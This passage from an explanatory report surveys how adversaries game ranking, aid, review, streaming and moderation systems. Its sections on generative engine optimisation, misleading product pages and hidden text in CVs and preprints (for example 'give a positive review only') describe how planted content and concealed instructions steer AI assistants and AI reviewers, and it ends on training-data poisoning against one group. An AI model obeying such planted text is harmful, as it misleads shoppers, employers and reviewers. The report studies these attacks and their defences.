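The rings exposed themselves by reusing details across applications. At one college, investigators traced more than 400 aid applications to a handful of phone numbers, Fortune reported. The federal case began when the Education Department's inspector general noticed suspicious patterns and referred them to the FBI's office in Richmond, Virginia.

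On 29 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the first charges from this investigation, Operation Ghostbusters (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). Three defendants in New Jersey allegedly worked with people in Kenya to obtain more than $1 million, keeping a share and sending the rest to associates of a supposed safari company. A Kenyan national charged in Virginia is the defendant with the 700 refund deposits worth $1.44 million. Another, charged in Nebraska, allegedly kept 30% of the proceeds and sent the remainder to Kenya. The authorities also seized more than $750,000 in cryptocurrency.

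These are still accusations. ABC News' *Feds charge 5 people as part of alleged sprawling 'ghost students' probe* (2026) reports that the Nebraska defendant pleaded not guilty, that the New Jersey defendants had not yet entered pleas, and that the schemes appeared to be unrelated. On 5 December, *Operation Ghostbusters* (McClallen, 2026) reported five arrests in Kenya over an alleged $1.8 million.

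Official figures for the size of the problem differ widely because they count different things:

| Amount | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $2.9 million | Aid taken in the schemes charged in October 2026 | ABC News |
| Over $32 million | Losses that investigators have identified from similar schemes | allAfrica |
| About $90 million | Aid paid to ineligible students, including $30 million in dead people's names | Fortune |
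| Nearly $130 million | Aid associated with 830,840 suspect student-aid IDs | allAfrica |
| Over $200 million | Suspected total of the wider fraud | allAfrica |
| Over $350 million | Ghost-student fraud investigated over five years | Good Morning America |

Most of the 830,840 suspect IDs had probably never produced a payment. Refunds in the Virginia case averaged about $2,060. If a successful ID typically brought in one refund of that size, about 63,000 IDs, or fewer than 8% of the total, would account for the whole $130 million. Investigators still recommended that the Education Department disable the suspect IDs, which would stop future thefts but might also lock out real students.

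California's figures show a similar gap. Hayes reports that the large number of fake applications to the state's colleges in 2024 cost $13 million in state and federal money, so the colleges seem to have stopped most of the fake applicants before paying them.

Taxpayers lose the grants, but the people whose names are on the loans can be harmed much more. Some learned that they were listed as students at colleges hundreds of miles away. NewsNation's *‘Ghost students’ scam targeting federal student loans* describes victims who spent months on the phone trying to clear debts they never took on, and real students who could not get into courses they needed to graduate.

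### Different adversaries, different defences

Applicants acting alone are only a minor part of these cases. Camacho and Conover mention stories of Colombians who hid their possessions before an interview or borrowed a neighbour's children. Such a family does all the work and takes all the risk for only one family's benefit. Random audits with a moderate penalty work well here, as does a benefit that tapers off instead of ending at a single score. Elaborate checks on everyone would probably cost more than these families take.

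Insurers, doctors and municipal officials are harder to deter with audits of single cases, because each false entry is easy to defend as a judgement or a mistake. But they make many entries under their own names, so an operator can compare them with their peers, and they have licences, contracts and jobs to lose. The operator can also stop them from supplying the data on which their own reward depends. The American liver allocation system did this by replacing doctors' decisions about intensive care with blood tests, but in Germany doctors could still game the MELD score through its easiest input, the entry for dialysis. German hospitals now need a doctor from outside the transplant team to approve its decisions, so falsifying an entry takes at least two people.

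An organised ring can repeat a trick hundreds of times, but repetition is also its main weakness. Suppose each fake application has a 1% chance of being caught. A person who submits only one will almost certainly get away with it. A ring that submits 700 can expect about seven to be caught, and the chance that none are caught is less than one in a thousand. Any one of those caught can lead investigators to the rest if the applications share a phone number or bank account.

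Rings know this, and they pay to keep their applications separate. The alleged 30% cut in Nebraska shows roughly what it costs to move the money. According to TechSpot, dozens of Americans opened bank accounts to receive stolen aid, and investigators could find and question each of them. AI has done little to make such accounts cheaper, so they are still better to check than coursework.

Operators are adopting AI as well. Graham (2026), in *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts*, reports that in September 2026 the chief strategy officer of the Social Security Administration's inspector general's office described the government as turning to AI to fight fraud and criminals as turning to it to commit fraud. Yet much of the clearest evidence in these cases could be found without AI, by comparing records and counting: 400 applications that shared a few phone numbers,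 one Social Security number in 40 states, 45,000 people with the same score on the same day. The states that paid the same claimant 29 times could have made these comparisons in 2020 if they had shared their lists.

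## Undeserved rank and income on platforms

Search engines, online shops and streaming services rank items using signals such as links, clicks, ratings, plays and the text of web pages, and the ranking then determines who gets seen and paid. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of position alone in a mock online shop where AI models did the buying. They placed eight products at random in a grid of two rows. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 was 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

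A high position also attracts more clicks, plays and reviews, which the system counts as further evidence of quality. A false boost that lasts a few days can therefore lead to genuine activity that still counts in the item's favor after the boost ends.

Platforms are vulnerable when they rely on signals that a stranger can easily produce. Falsifying Colombia's poverty scores took access to municipal records, but anyone can post a link or open a streaming account. An operator can require signals that are harder to produce, for instance by accepting reviews only from people who bought the product, but this leaves it with fewer signals and makes it harder for new sellers to get noticed.

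### Links as votes

Early search engines ranked pages mainly by their words, which the page's owner controls. In 1998 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, proposed counting links from other pages as votes. Their score for a page *p*, called PageRank, is

PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* Σ PR(*q*)/*L*(*q*).

The sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*. *L*(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*, *N* is the number of pages on the web, and *d* is usually 0.85. Each page passes on 85% of its score, split equally among the pages it links to, so a link from a popular page is worth more than one from an obscure page.

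Even a page with no incoming links gets the minimum score of (1 − *d*)/*N*, counted here as one unit. Somebody who sets up 100 empty pages that link only to their shop adds 100 × 0.85 = 85 units to the shop's score, raising it from 1 to 86. If the shop links back to those 100 pages and nowhere else, the score circulates among them and the shop ends up with about 310 units. Spammers built such "link farms" in large numbers.

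Search engine operators responded by making easily created links count for less. In 2004, researchers at Stanford and Yahoo proposed TrustRank, which gives a starting score only to sites that people have checked, so 100 new pages start with no score to pass on. In 2005, the main search engines introduced a tag that blog owners could use to stop links in spam comments from counting.

In 2012 Google began to demote sites that seemed to have bought links. This let people harm a rival by buying bad links to the rival's site. Google soon let site owners disown links, and since 2016 it has mostly ignored bad links instead of punishing the site they point to. Ignoring a false signal is safer than penalising whoever appears to benefit from it, since the operator often can't tell who produced it.

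### Getting into the AI's answer

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) found that Google showed an AI-written summary above the ordinary results for 51.5% of a representative set of real queries. These summaries and the answers of AI assistants draw on a small number of web pages. Across 651 queries over three months, *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited an average of two pages per answer and Gemini ten. Most of ChatGPT's citations (64%) went to the websites of companies that sell the product or service. Gemini mostly cited third-party sites, and 13% of its citations went to Reddit, where anyone can post.

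Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is marketers' term for trying to get into AI-generated answers. Some of it is harmless, such as putting a clear summary at the top of a page. In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on pages they had optimised themselves, then ran it on 10,095 pages from real search results. It flagged 8.9% of them. The share was 7.0% among pages last modified in 2024 and 16.4% among those last modified in 2026.

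Part of that rise may be due to detector error. In tests, the detector wrongly flagged unoptimised pages about 11 percentage points more often when they were written by AI than when they were written by people. If a larger share of the newer pages is AI-written, the detector would flag more of them even if optimisation had not become more common.

The best evidence of an organised operation comes from China. For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid a GEO vendor to publish two articles about a company they had invented. They searched for other brands that the same accounts promoted to find more accounts, and kept those that showed signs of coordination, such as posting about the same obscure brand within a day of each other. They found 1,985 such accounts, which had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. On Bilibili, the platform they studied most closely, the typical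 account had nine followers, but the vendor didn't need human readers as long as AI assistants retrieved the articles.

Tang and colleagues then asked nine Chinese and American assistants for recommendations in product categories that the network promoted. Of the 1,580 pages that the assistants cited, 4.5% came directly from the network's accounts. Including likely copies on other sites raises the share to 7.2%. Including every page that names the client raises it to 20%, which is an upper bound because some of those pages are independent coverage. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, cited the network most, at 18% on the strictest count. It draws heavily on Baidu's own publishing platform, where the network has many accounts.

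It is harder to tell whether the articles changed what the assistants recommended, so customers of such vendors may be paying for very little. In a second set of 334 answers, the assistants named the network's client 52% of the time and a leading brand in the same category 68% of the time. Some of the clients also had genuine press coverage, which could explain why such obscure brands were named so often, and clients that had published more articles were not named more often. Clients appeared in at least 79% of answers in five product categories and in at most 17% in four others, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

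The network had published 1,185 articles naming a client's bicycle brand, many of which described a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with that brand as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs, but Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. Assistants also mentioned a stock-advice firm's regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers, despite articles defending the firm. Planted articles probably work best where little independent information contradicts them.

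Checking the articles one at a time is unlikely to stop this. After a national television programme exposed the practice in March 2026, the network shifted from ranked lists to other formats. Ranked lists fell from 50% of its main Bilibili placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. The accounts still posted about the same clients in the same weeks and copied each other's titles. As with ghost students, this repetition reveals the operation, and Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants treat a cluster of coordinated pages as one source.

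### Misleading product pages

*SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested in a controlled experiment how a single misleading web page affects AI product recommendations. The researchers wrote 600 shopping requests for products such as baby monitors and office chairs, each with firm requirements. They gave AI models a list of candidate products and the relevant web pages. They then rewrote one page, controlled by the seller of an unsuitable product, in 22 ways. Some versions claimed a feature the product lacked or left out a limitation. Others posed as an independent buyer's guide or gave instructions to the AI. For comparison, the researchers also wrote a truthful page in the same format.

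The table shows how often the unsuitable product reached the model's top three, averaged over the eight most realistic kinds of rewriting.

| Model | Truthful page | Misleading page | Misleading page, with claims checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 39.1% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7% | 90.9% | 73.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, did only slightly better, going from 4.6% to 72.6%. With Gemma, a product that suited the shopper best still made the top three in 68% of cases, down from 71%. But the first-place product broke one of the shopper's firm requirements in 76% of cases, up from 17%.

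The last column shows results for the best of five defences, in which the model had to list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes a related step in which the model first sorts search results into those it can rely on, those it may use only as a fallback and those it must not cite. Simply asking the model to give reasons and citations for its recommendations was unreliable, and with Qwen and Devstral it made the unsuitable product slightly more likely to reach the top three.

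These figures overstate what a typical seller could achieve, because the researchers gave the page directly to the model, whereas a real seller would first have to get an assistant to retrieve it. The effects were much smaller in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, where a seller's AI agent tried once to improve a product's description, using data on competitors' sales. This raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The gain was statistically significant in only a quarter of the experiments. Still, with eight products the average share is 12.5%, so a gain of five points would be worth having, and the rewrite costs almost nothing.

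### Fake profiles and fake reviews

Recommenders that compare people's tastes have a weakness that a simple average does not. Suppose a bookshop predicts how much Ana will like a new book by finding the four readers whose ratings of three bestsellers are closest to hers, and averaging their ratings of the new book. Ana rated the bestsellers 5, 4 and 2, and a reader's distance from her is the sum of the differences between their ratings and hers.

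| Reader | Ratings of the bestsellers | Distance from Ana | Rating of the new book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 5, 4, 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Chloe | 4, 4, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 5, 3, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ella | 3, 4, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two fake profiles | 5, 4, 2 | 0 | 5 |

Without the fake profiles, the prediction is (2 + 1 + 3 + 2)/4 = 2. The two fake profiles displace Dev and Ella and raise the prediction to (5 + 5 + 2 + 1)/4 = 3.25. If 1,000 honest readers had rated the book 2 on average, the same two profiles would have raised the simple average to only 2.006.

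The adversary doesn't need to know anything about Ana, because a fake profile that gives each bestseller its usual rating resembles many ordinary readers. Shyong Lam and John Riedl found in 2004 that methods that compare items instead of people were harder to manipulate this way. An operator can also give new accounts less weight or look for groups of profiles that agree too closely.

Reviews influence shoppers directly as well as through rankings. The economist Michael Luca estimated in 2011 that an extra star on Yelp raised a Seattle restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%. For a restaurant that takes in $1 million a year, an extra star would be worth $50,000 to $90,000, far more than a batch of fake reviews is likely to cost.

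In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied how Amazon sellers buy reviews. Sellers recruited people in private Facebook groups to buy a product and leave a five-star review, then refunded the price. Accepting reviews only from buyers doesn't stop this, because the reviewers do buy the product. The researchers found that ratings and review numbers rose for a short time after a seller started recruiting. To separate the effect of fake reviews on sales from that of other marketing, they used a period when Amazon suddenly deleted many more reviews than usual. They concluded that the fake reviews had a large effect on sales.

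After sellers stopped buying fake reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that the sellers were mostly promoting poor products and that their customers were disappointed, although fake reviews could in principle help shoppers discover a good new product.

People now use chatbots to write reviews too. In its trust and safety report for 2025, Yelp said its software had filtered out nearly 500,000 reviews that it suspected were AI-generated, out of about 22 million that people contributed that year, or roughly one in 44. This count differs from the number of fake reviews because Yelp bans all AI-written reviews, including those by real customers who asked a chatbot to tidy up their wording, and because the count leaves out false reviews that people were paid to write by hand.

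Yelp closed nearly 2,000 accounts in the US and Canada for links to review exchange rings or similar activity, and found more than 1,100 groups, posts or individuals trying to trade or pay for reviews. It reported many of them to the sites where they operated, such as Facebook and Reddit, which acted on 60% of the reports. Yelp closed 1.3 million accounts for all reasons, but that total has little to do with restaurant ratings because about 890,000 of the accounts were fake airline support lines. Yelp can also suspend posting on a business's page when the business goes viral and strangers flood the page.

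### Plays that nobody heard

From 2017 to 2024, Michael Smith of North Carolina used thousands of fake accounts to play songs he owned, most of them AI-generated (Cowen, 2026, *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison*). Few people wanted to hear the music. The scheme ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time and brought in more than $8 million (Compton, 2026, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*).

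According to the indictment, Smith calculated in 2017 that 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, would produce 661,440 daily plays, worth $3,307 at half a cent per play. Half a million daily plays of one unknown song would have looked suspicious, so Smith spread them over an enormous catalogue of AI-generated songs. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that the bots generated 80.9 million plays in a single month of 2023. At half a cent each, they would have earned about $400,000.

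Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026 and was sentenced on 6 October to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for close to four years. Cooke (2026) writes in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that the industry still welcomed the sentence as a deterrent.

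Other musicians paid for most of this, because streaming services typically pool their royalties and divide them by share of plays. If the pool is $1 million and listeners play 200 million songs, each play earns half a cent. If bots add 10 million plays, each play earns 0.476 cents. The service still pays out $1 million, so the fraudster's share, about $47,600, comes entirely from honest musicians. A musician with a million plays gets $4,762 instead of $5,000 and has no way to notice.

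Paying each subscriber's fee only to the musicians that subscriber played would remove most of the profit, because a bot account could never earn more than its own subscription fee. Under the pooled rule, one of Smith's planned accounts would have earned about $95 a month, several times the price of a subscription. SoundCloud adopted a version of the subscriber-based rule in 2021. The rule resembles the falsification-proof rules described earlier, though fraudsters could still profit from stolen accounts.

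People who receive no royalties can still profit from fake plays, because prediction markets let them bet on which song will top a chart. In the last days of June 2026, plays of Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" jumped 70% overnight, CBS News reported, and the song went to number one on Spotify's daily US chart. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial plays, and the song dropped to fourth. *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets* (Gil, 2026) reports that the prediction market Kalshi had by then paid out on bets about which artists would have a US number one in June.

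Caleb Davies, a trader who follows the charts, put the odds of such a jump by chance at one in 77 octillion. That figure probably assumes that daily changes follow a bell curve, but they don't for songs that suddenly go viral. Spotify's finding that the plays were artificial is much better evidence. Nobody has proved that bettors were behind them, and according to The Next Web (2026), there is no suggestion that Todd or Todd's team was involved.

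Spotify says it doesn't pay royalties on manipulated plays. This policy would have deterred Smith if Spotify had caught the plays in time, but it doesn't deter somebody who is paid by a betting market. Spotify asked Kalshi and its competitor Polymarket to remove its logo, according to Semafor's *Prediction market fraud fears grow on suspicious wagers* (2026). A more useful change would be for the markets to pay out on a chart only after Spotify has finished correcting it.

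### Drivers who turn down rides

Ride-hailing platforms match drivers with passengers, and drivers can influence the result by refusing work. Chicago Booth Review's *A Tool to Help Algorithms Cope with Human ‘Gaming’* (2022) gives the example of a driver who claims to be unavailable, hoping the next request will be closer or better paid. Drivers can also act together. In 2019, television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were switching off their apps at the same time. The platforms detected a shortage and raised prices, and the drivers switched their apps back on.

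Drivers refuse some trips because their pay is badly designed. Suppose drivers normally earn 50 cents a minute, and a surge in demand doubles that rate for any trip that starts in the next 20 minutes. A 40-minute trip pays $40. Two ten-minute trips pay $20, and working the other 20 minutes at the normal rate brings the total to $30. A driver earns more by refusing short trips, even if it takes another ten minutes to get a long one.

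The platform can fix this by paying the surge rate only for the part of a trip that uses up surge time. The long trip then pays $20 + $10 = $30, the same as the alternative. That is $10 more than its normal price, and any trip longer than 20 minutes would earn the same extra. Nikhil Garg and Hamid Nazerzadeh prove a general version of this result in *Driver Surge Pricing*. Adding a roughly fixed amount to fares, instead of multiplying them, largely removes drivers' reason to be selective. Their work informed Uber's switch to additive surge pay.

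Economists also have a general method for making honest reporting each participant's best strategy, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. It charges each participant the loss their presence causes the others. If an airport pickup is worth $12 to one driver and $9 to another, the first driver gets it and pays the $9 that the second loses. Exaggerating can only win a driver rides that cost more than they are worth, and understating can only lose the driver rides that are worth more than they cost.

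VCG requires the platform to find the best possible assignment, which can take far too long with thousands of drivers and passengers. Platforms use faster approximate methods, but these break VCG's guarantee that people do best by reporting honestly. Dughmi, Hartline, Kleinberg and Niazadeh showed in 2021 how to restore the guarantee by adding payments to such a method, while keeping the assignments about as good. The designer can then work on the matching problem without worrying about incentives. These guarantees apply only to drivers who act alone, not to a car park full of drivers who have agreed to switch off their apps.

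### Text that only the machine reads

Recruiters and scientific reviewers increasingly use language models to judge documents, and some authors hide instructions to the model in white or tiny type, which a person won't notice but the model processes like any other text. By the test for adversarial examples given earlier, the flaw is in the model, because a human judge applying the same criteria would not be fooled.

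The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the staffing firm ManpowerGroup found hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly a tenth of those it scanned with AI. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 scientific preprints, from 14 institutions in eight countries, that contained hidden requests such as "give a positive review only". Some authors said the text was a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. That defence is hard to accept, because the request would benefit the author if a reviewer's AI followed it.

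In *Are We There Yet?* (2024), Rui Ye and colleagues found that hidden text raised the scores AI reviewers gave. They also simulated a conference where authors manipulated 5% of the reviews. About 12% of the papers that belonged in the top 30% dropped out of it, although their own authors had done nothing wrong.

The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning said in 2025 that they considered such hidden prompts scientific misconduct, and compared them to bribing a reviewer. For the 2026 conference, they hid their own instructions in the papers they sent out for review, for any chatbot to include particular phrases in its review. Some reviewers who had agreed not to use AI returned reviews containing the phrases, and the conference rejected almost 500 papers that these reviewers had submitted.

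An operator can defeat invisible text by giving the model only what a person would see on the page. This doesn't stop visible persuasion, which Wen and colleagues found to be at least as powerful with two of their three main models. With Gemma, a page that addressed instructions to the AI got an unsuitable product into the top three 76% of the time, while a page that selectively compared it with other products did so 84% of the time. Telling the models to ignore instructions in their sources made almost no difference, because most of the misleading pages contained no instructions.

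### Private gains and shared losses

Suppose two equally good restaurants share 100 customers, each worth $10. A restaurant that buys a $200 batch of fake reviews gets 80 of the customers if the other buys none.

| | The other stays honest | The other buys reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Stay honest | $500 | $200 |
| Buy reviews | $600 | $300 |

Buying is the better choice whatever the other restaurant does. If both buy, they share the customers equally, as before, but each is $200 poorer. The same logic applies to musicians who share a royalty pool and brands that compete for a place in an AI's answer. An adversary can also reach the same rank by pushing competitors down, for example by mass-reporting a competitor's listing.

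Customers also lose when the restaurants differ in quality. The platform, however, serves 100 diners in every cell of the table, and a streaming service pays out the same pool whether people or bots listen. An operator may eventually lose its users' trust, but until then it bears little of the damage and pays the full cost of preventing it.

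## Attacks that make a service worse for other people

Some attackers want only to cause harm, unlike a restaurant that mass-reports a rival's listing to gain customers. They can misuse a mechanism meant to protect users, such as the button for reporting abuse, flood the operator with more work than it can handle, or corrupt a model so that it fails for a chosen group of people. The first two attacks are well documented, but the evidence for the third comes almost entirely from experiments.

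### Mass reporting

Platforms can't read everything people post, so they rely on users to complain. Many complaints about one post are normally strong evidence against it. Suppose one viewer in 10,000 complains about a harmless post, by mistake or out of spite. A harmless post with 10,000 viewers in an hour would then draw about one complaint, and the chance of it drawing 20 would be less than one in a billion billion. A platform might reasonably remove any post that gets 20 complaints in an hour and review it later.

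This reasoning assumes that viewers decide independently. Somebody with a chat group of 100 people can produce 20 complaints about any post they choose, and those complaints are not evidence about the post itself.

The best account of such a group is *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?* (Zhang, Xu and Liu, 2024), which draws on three months spent in a county-level internet censorship office in eastern China in 2022. The office had seven employees to watch more than 60 platforms and no power to order a post's removal. Its staff used the same report button as everyone else, mostly against posts about local grievances and embarrassments, such as jokes about the new mayor's clothes. They had little success when reporting individually, because platforms give less weight to reports from accounts that often report without good reason.

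The office therefore set up a chat group of nearly 100 people, most of them on loan from other government offices, who all reported the same post within a short time. In one week, the group targeted 301 posts, and the platforms removed 286 (95%). The reason members gave for reporting a post hardly mattered. One officer told the researchers that when enough complaints arrive at once, the platforms delete the post without reviewing it.

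The 95% figure comes from the office's own weekly summary, and the office had an incentive to impress its superiors. Some of the posts may also have disappeared for other reasons. But the researchers watched the group at work and found such rates typical. They estimated that the week's effort took several thousand reports, probably only 10 to 30 per post.

Discounting frequent complainers made the attack harder. The office couldn't get around this just by opening new accounts, because platforms link each account to a phone number and a device. It needed more people with phones, and even asked the visiting researchers to lend theirs. A government office that can borrow staff can easily find enough people, but a lone troublemaker probably can't.

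Mass reporting is much harder to establish from the outside. In March 2026 Adonay Berhane, Ethiopia's most-followed TikTok creator, posted what he said could be his "last video" after the platform removed many of his others. Sugebo (2026), in *When AI moderation becomes a weapon*, reports that Ethiopian creators blame coordinated complaints for a wave of removals and suspensions, and that some believe takedowns are for sale, which Sugebo says needs verification. In a reply published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (BHRRC, *Ethiopia*), TikTok says that the article offers no concrete evidence and that the company acts on violations of its rules, "not the number of reports".

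The attack could work even if TikTok follows its policy perfectly. TikTok says it reviews a video after users report it, so the people who report videos help choose which ones get reviewed. Suppose reviews wrongly find a violation in 5% of harmless videos. If a group reports all 200 of a creator's harmless videos, the creator can expect to lose ten and will look like a persistent offender. The error rate may well be higher in Ethiopia, because moderation models have been trained on much less Amharic or Tigrinya text than English. Only TikTok has the records that could show whether Berhane lost videos this way.

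### False copyright claims

One person can get a post removed by filing a copyright claim. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform escapes liability for what its users copy if it promptly takes down material that somebody complains about. It has no duty to check whether the complaint is valid. Waugh (2026), in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*, explains that if the accused user objects, the platform must wait 10 to 14 business days before restoring the post, to give the claimant time to sue. A false claim made three weeks before an election can therefore keep a post offline until the vote, even if the user's appeal succeeds.

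Before Tanzania's 2020 election, the digital-rights group Access Now received reports of hundreds of false copyright claims against activists on Twitter. Stanford Internet Observatory's *The New Copyright Trolls* describes how the attackers copied an activist's tweets onto a website, backdated the copy to look older than the original, and then used fake accounts to accuse the activist of copying. To contest a claim, activists had to hand over personal information, and at least one of them relied on anonymity for safety. Twitter suspended at least two of the targets and later reinstated them. In December 2021, it announced that it had removed the network of 268 accounts, which supported the Tanzanian government.

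People now sell this as a service. In the summer of 2026, YouTube deleted the channel of Monitori, a Georgian news outlet, over three claims against videos on subjects such as a politician's wife's luxury handbags. OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026) reports that a Monitori journalist posed as a customer and wrote to one of the claimants, who said he worked from India, charged $3,000 to $5,000, and did not know who had ordered this job. When she revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw the claims for $380 a video. Days after YouTube deleted the channel, Facebook took down Monitori's page over another false claim. Facebook restored the page when Monitori objected, and YouTube eventually restored the channel. Alberto Fittarelli of Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, told OCCRP that people underestimate this kind of attack because a platform's other users can't see it.

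Waugh found freelancers offering cheaper takedown requests, for as little as €20 each. One entity had an article about a gambling-marketing company removed from Google's search results by claiming that the article copied an unrelated Reddit post. The same entity had filed more than 10,000 requests. Because each claim costs almost nothing, an attacker can keep filing them even if 99 out of 100 fail.

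Research that Waugh cites suggests that 100 reviewers at Google handle more than a million requests a day. If they looked at every request, they would have less than three seconds for each in an eight-hour day, so software must decide most of them. Google has said that the vast majority of its removals come from people with a record of valid claims. That is probably true, but it doesn't help a publisher whose article somebody has targeted, and who may not even be told that it is gone.

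### A flood at the benefits office

The hypothetical benefits office described earlier receives 10,000 claims a week, flags 670 of them and can review 700. Suppose an adversary submits another 3,000 fake claims in one week, and the model flags 90% of them.

| | Ordinary week | Week of the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 180 | 2,880 |
| Honest claims flagged | 490 | 490 |
| All claims flagged | 670 | 3,370 |
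| Reviews that staff can do | 700 | 700 |
| Claims still waiting at the end of the week | 0 | 2,670 |
| Fraudulent claims paid without review | 20 | 320 |

Staff need nearly four weeks to clear the backlog of 2,670 claims, and the 490 honest claimants are waiting in the same queue as the fake ones. If staff take claims in random order, only about 100 of the 490 get an answer in the first week.

After the attack stops, the queue shrinks slowly because ordinary claims still produce 670 flags a week, leaving only 30 spare reviews for the backlog. Clearing it takes 2,670/30 = 89 weeks. If staff work in order of arrival, an honest claimant flagged just after the flood waits almost four weeks, and one flagged ten months later still waits about two. The one-week attack delays more than 43,000 other honest claimants. With capacity for another 100 reviews a week, the office would clear the backlog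 in about 21 weeks.

A better fraud model would make the queue longer, because flagging every fake would send another 300 claims to review. An adversary who only wants to cause delay can therefore use crude fakes, which take less work and are more likely to be flagged. But crude fakes tend to resemble one another, and staff who notice that hundreds of claims share a bank account can reject them together. The attack works best when every claim looks different, and language models have made such variety easy to produce.

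The flood also raises the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent from 27% to about 85%. A manager with a four-week backlog may be tempted to refuse every flagged claim, which would empty the queue but also reject the claims of the same 490 honest people.

An adversary can overload the office without adding claims, by making each claim longer. If reviews took twice as long, staff could complete only 350 a week, and the queue would grow by 320 claims a week.

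### Floods of complaints, comments and bug reports

Public offices already face both kinds of overload. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) searched 12 countries for surges in demand that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI, and found 84. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some submissions to German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, ran to more than 4,000 pages.

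The researchers don't claim that AI caused the surges, some of which began before the release of ChatGPT, and they describe the effects so far as moderate. In most cases, ordinary users sent the requests in good faith. A few cases involved organised campaigns, such as mass requests for official documents or mass challenges to voters' registrations. Challenges to registrations can tie up officials and also threaten eligible voters' places on the roll.

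An organisation of local government lawyers in Britain says that most complaints are now ten times as long as they used to be and that the longest known one is about 200 pages, according to a Guardian report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026). The complaints cover parking fines, rubbish collection and adult social care, so a family trying to arrange care may have to wait while staff read a long argument about a parking ticket. Checking such complaints takes far longer than generating them. *When AI floods government services*, by the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a case in which a municipality and a court spent a great deal of time refuting arguments based on sources that did not exist.

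Britain's housing ombudsman, who handles tenants' complaints about their landlords, received just over 7,000 complaints in 2025, up from 2,600 in 2022, according to *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026). A tenant with a damp flat has every right to use a chatbot to write a complaint, but a genuine complaint delays other tenants as much as a fake one does, so catching adversaries would solve only part of the problem.

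A flood of comments can also mislead officials about what the public wants. In June 2025, Southern California's air-quality board voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. Most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments. The agency had estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that a consultant with industry ties had hired a firm called CiviClick to generate the comments.

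The agency's staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, of whom two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them. Five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were fake. CiviClick markets itself as AI-powered but denies using AI to generate the comments in this campaign. The agency had no practical way to find out before the vote whether the comments came from 20,000 residents.

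Software companies and projects that invite outsiders to report security flaws have had similar trouble. The developers of curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of devices, stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026 because of AI-written junk. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the junk was no longer a problem, but reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, when the rate was already more than double that of earlier years. About 15–16% of them identified real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. The developers therefore had roughly four times as many real flaws to fix as a few years earlier, and filtering out bad reports can't reduce that work.

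On 1 October 2026, by contrast, Google suspended its reward programme for flaws in its open-source software until 2027. It said that automated reports were increasing and that most of them were invalid, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). It kept its other programmes open, along with one category of report within this one. But a careful researcher who finds an ordinary flaw in the software has lost the usual way of getting paid for it, because of reports that other people sent.

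### Poisoning a model against a group

An adversary can also tamper with a model's training data so that the model goes wrong for one group while working normally for everyone else, which researchers call subpopulation poisoning. Suppose the benefits office trains its fraud model on 10,000 past claims, of which 200 came from people living in hostels. The fraud rate was 2% both for hostel residents and for everyone else, so four of the hostel claims were fraudulent. An adversary then submits 50 clumsy fake claims from hostel addresses, and staff catch them all. When the office retrains the model, 54 of the 250 hostel claims in the training data are fraudulent, or 21.6%. In that data, hostel residents appear nearly eleven times as likely to commit fraud as other people.

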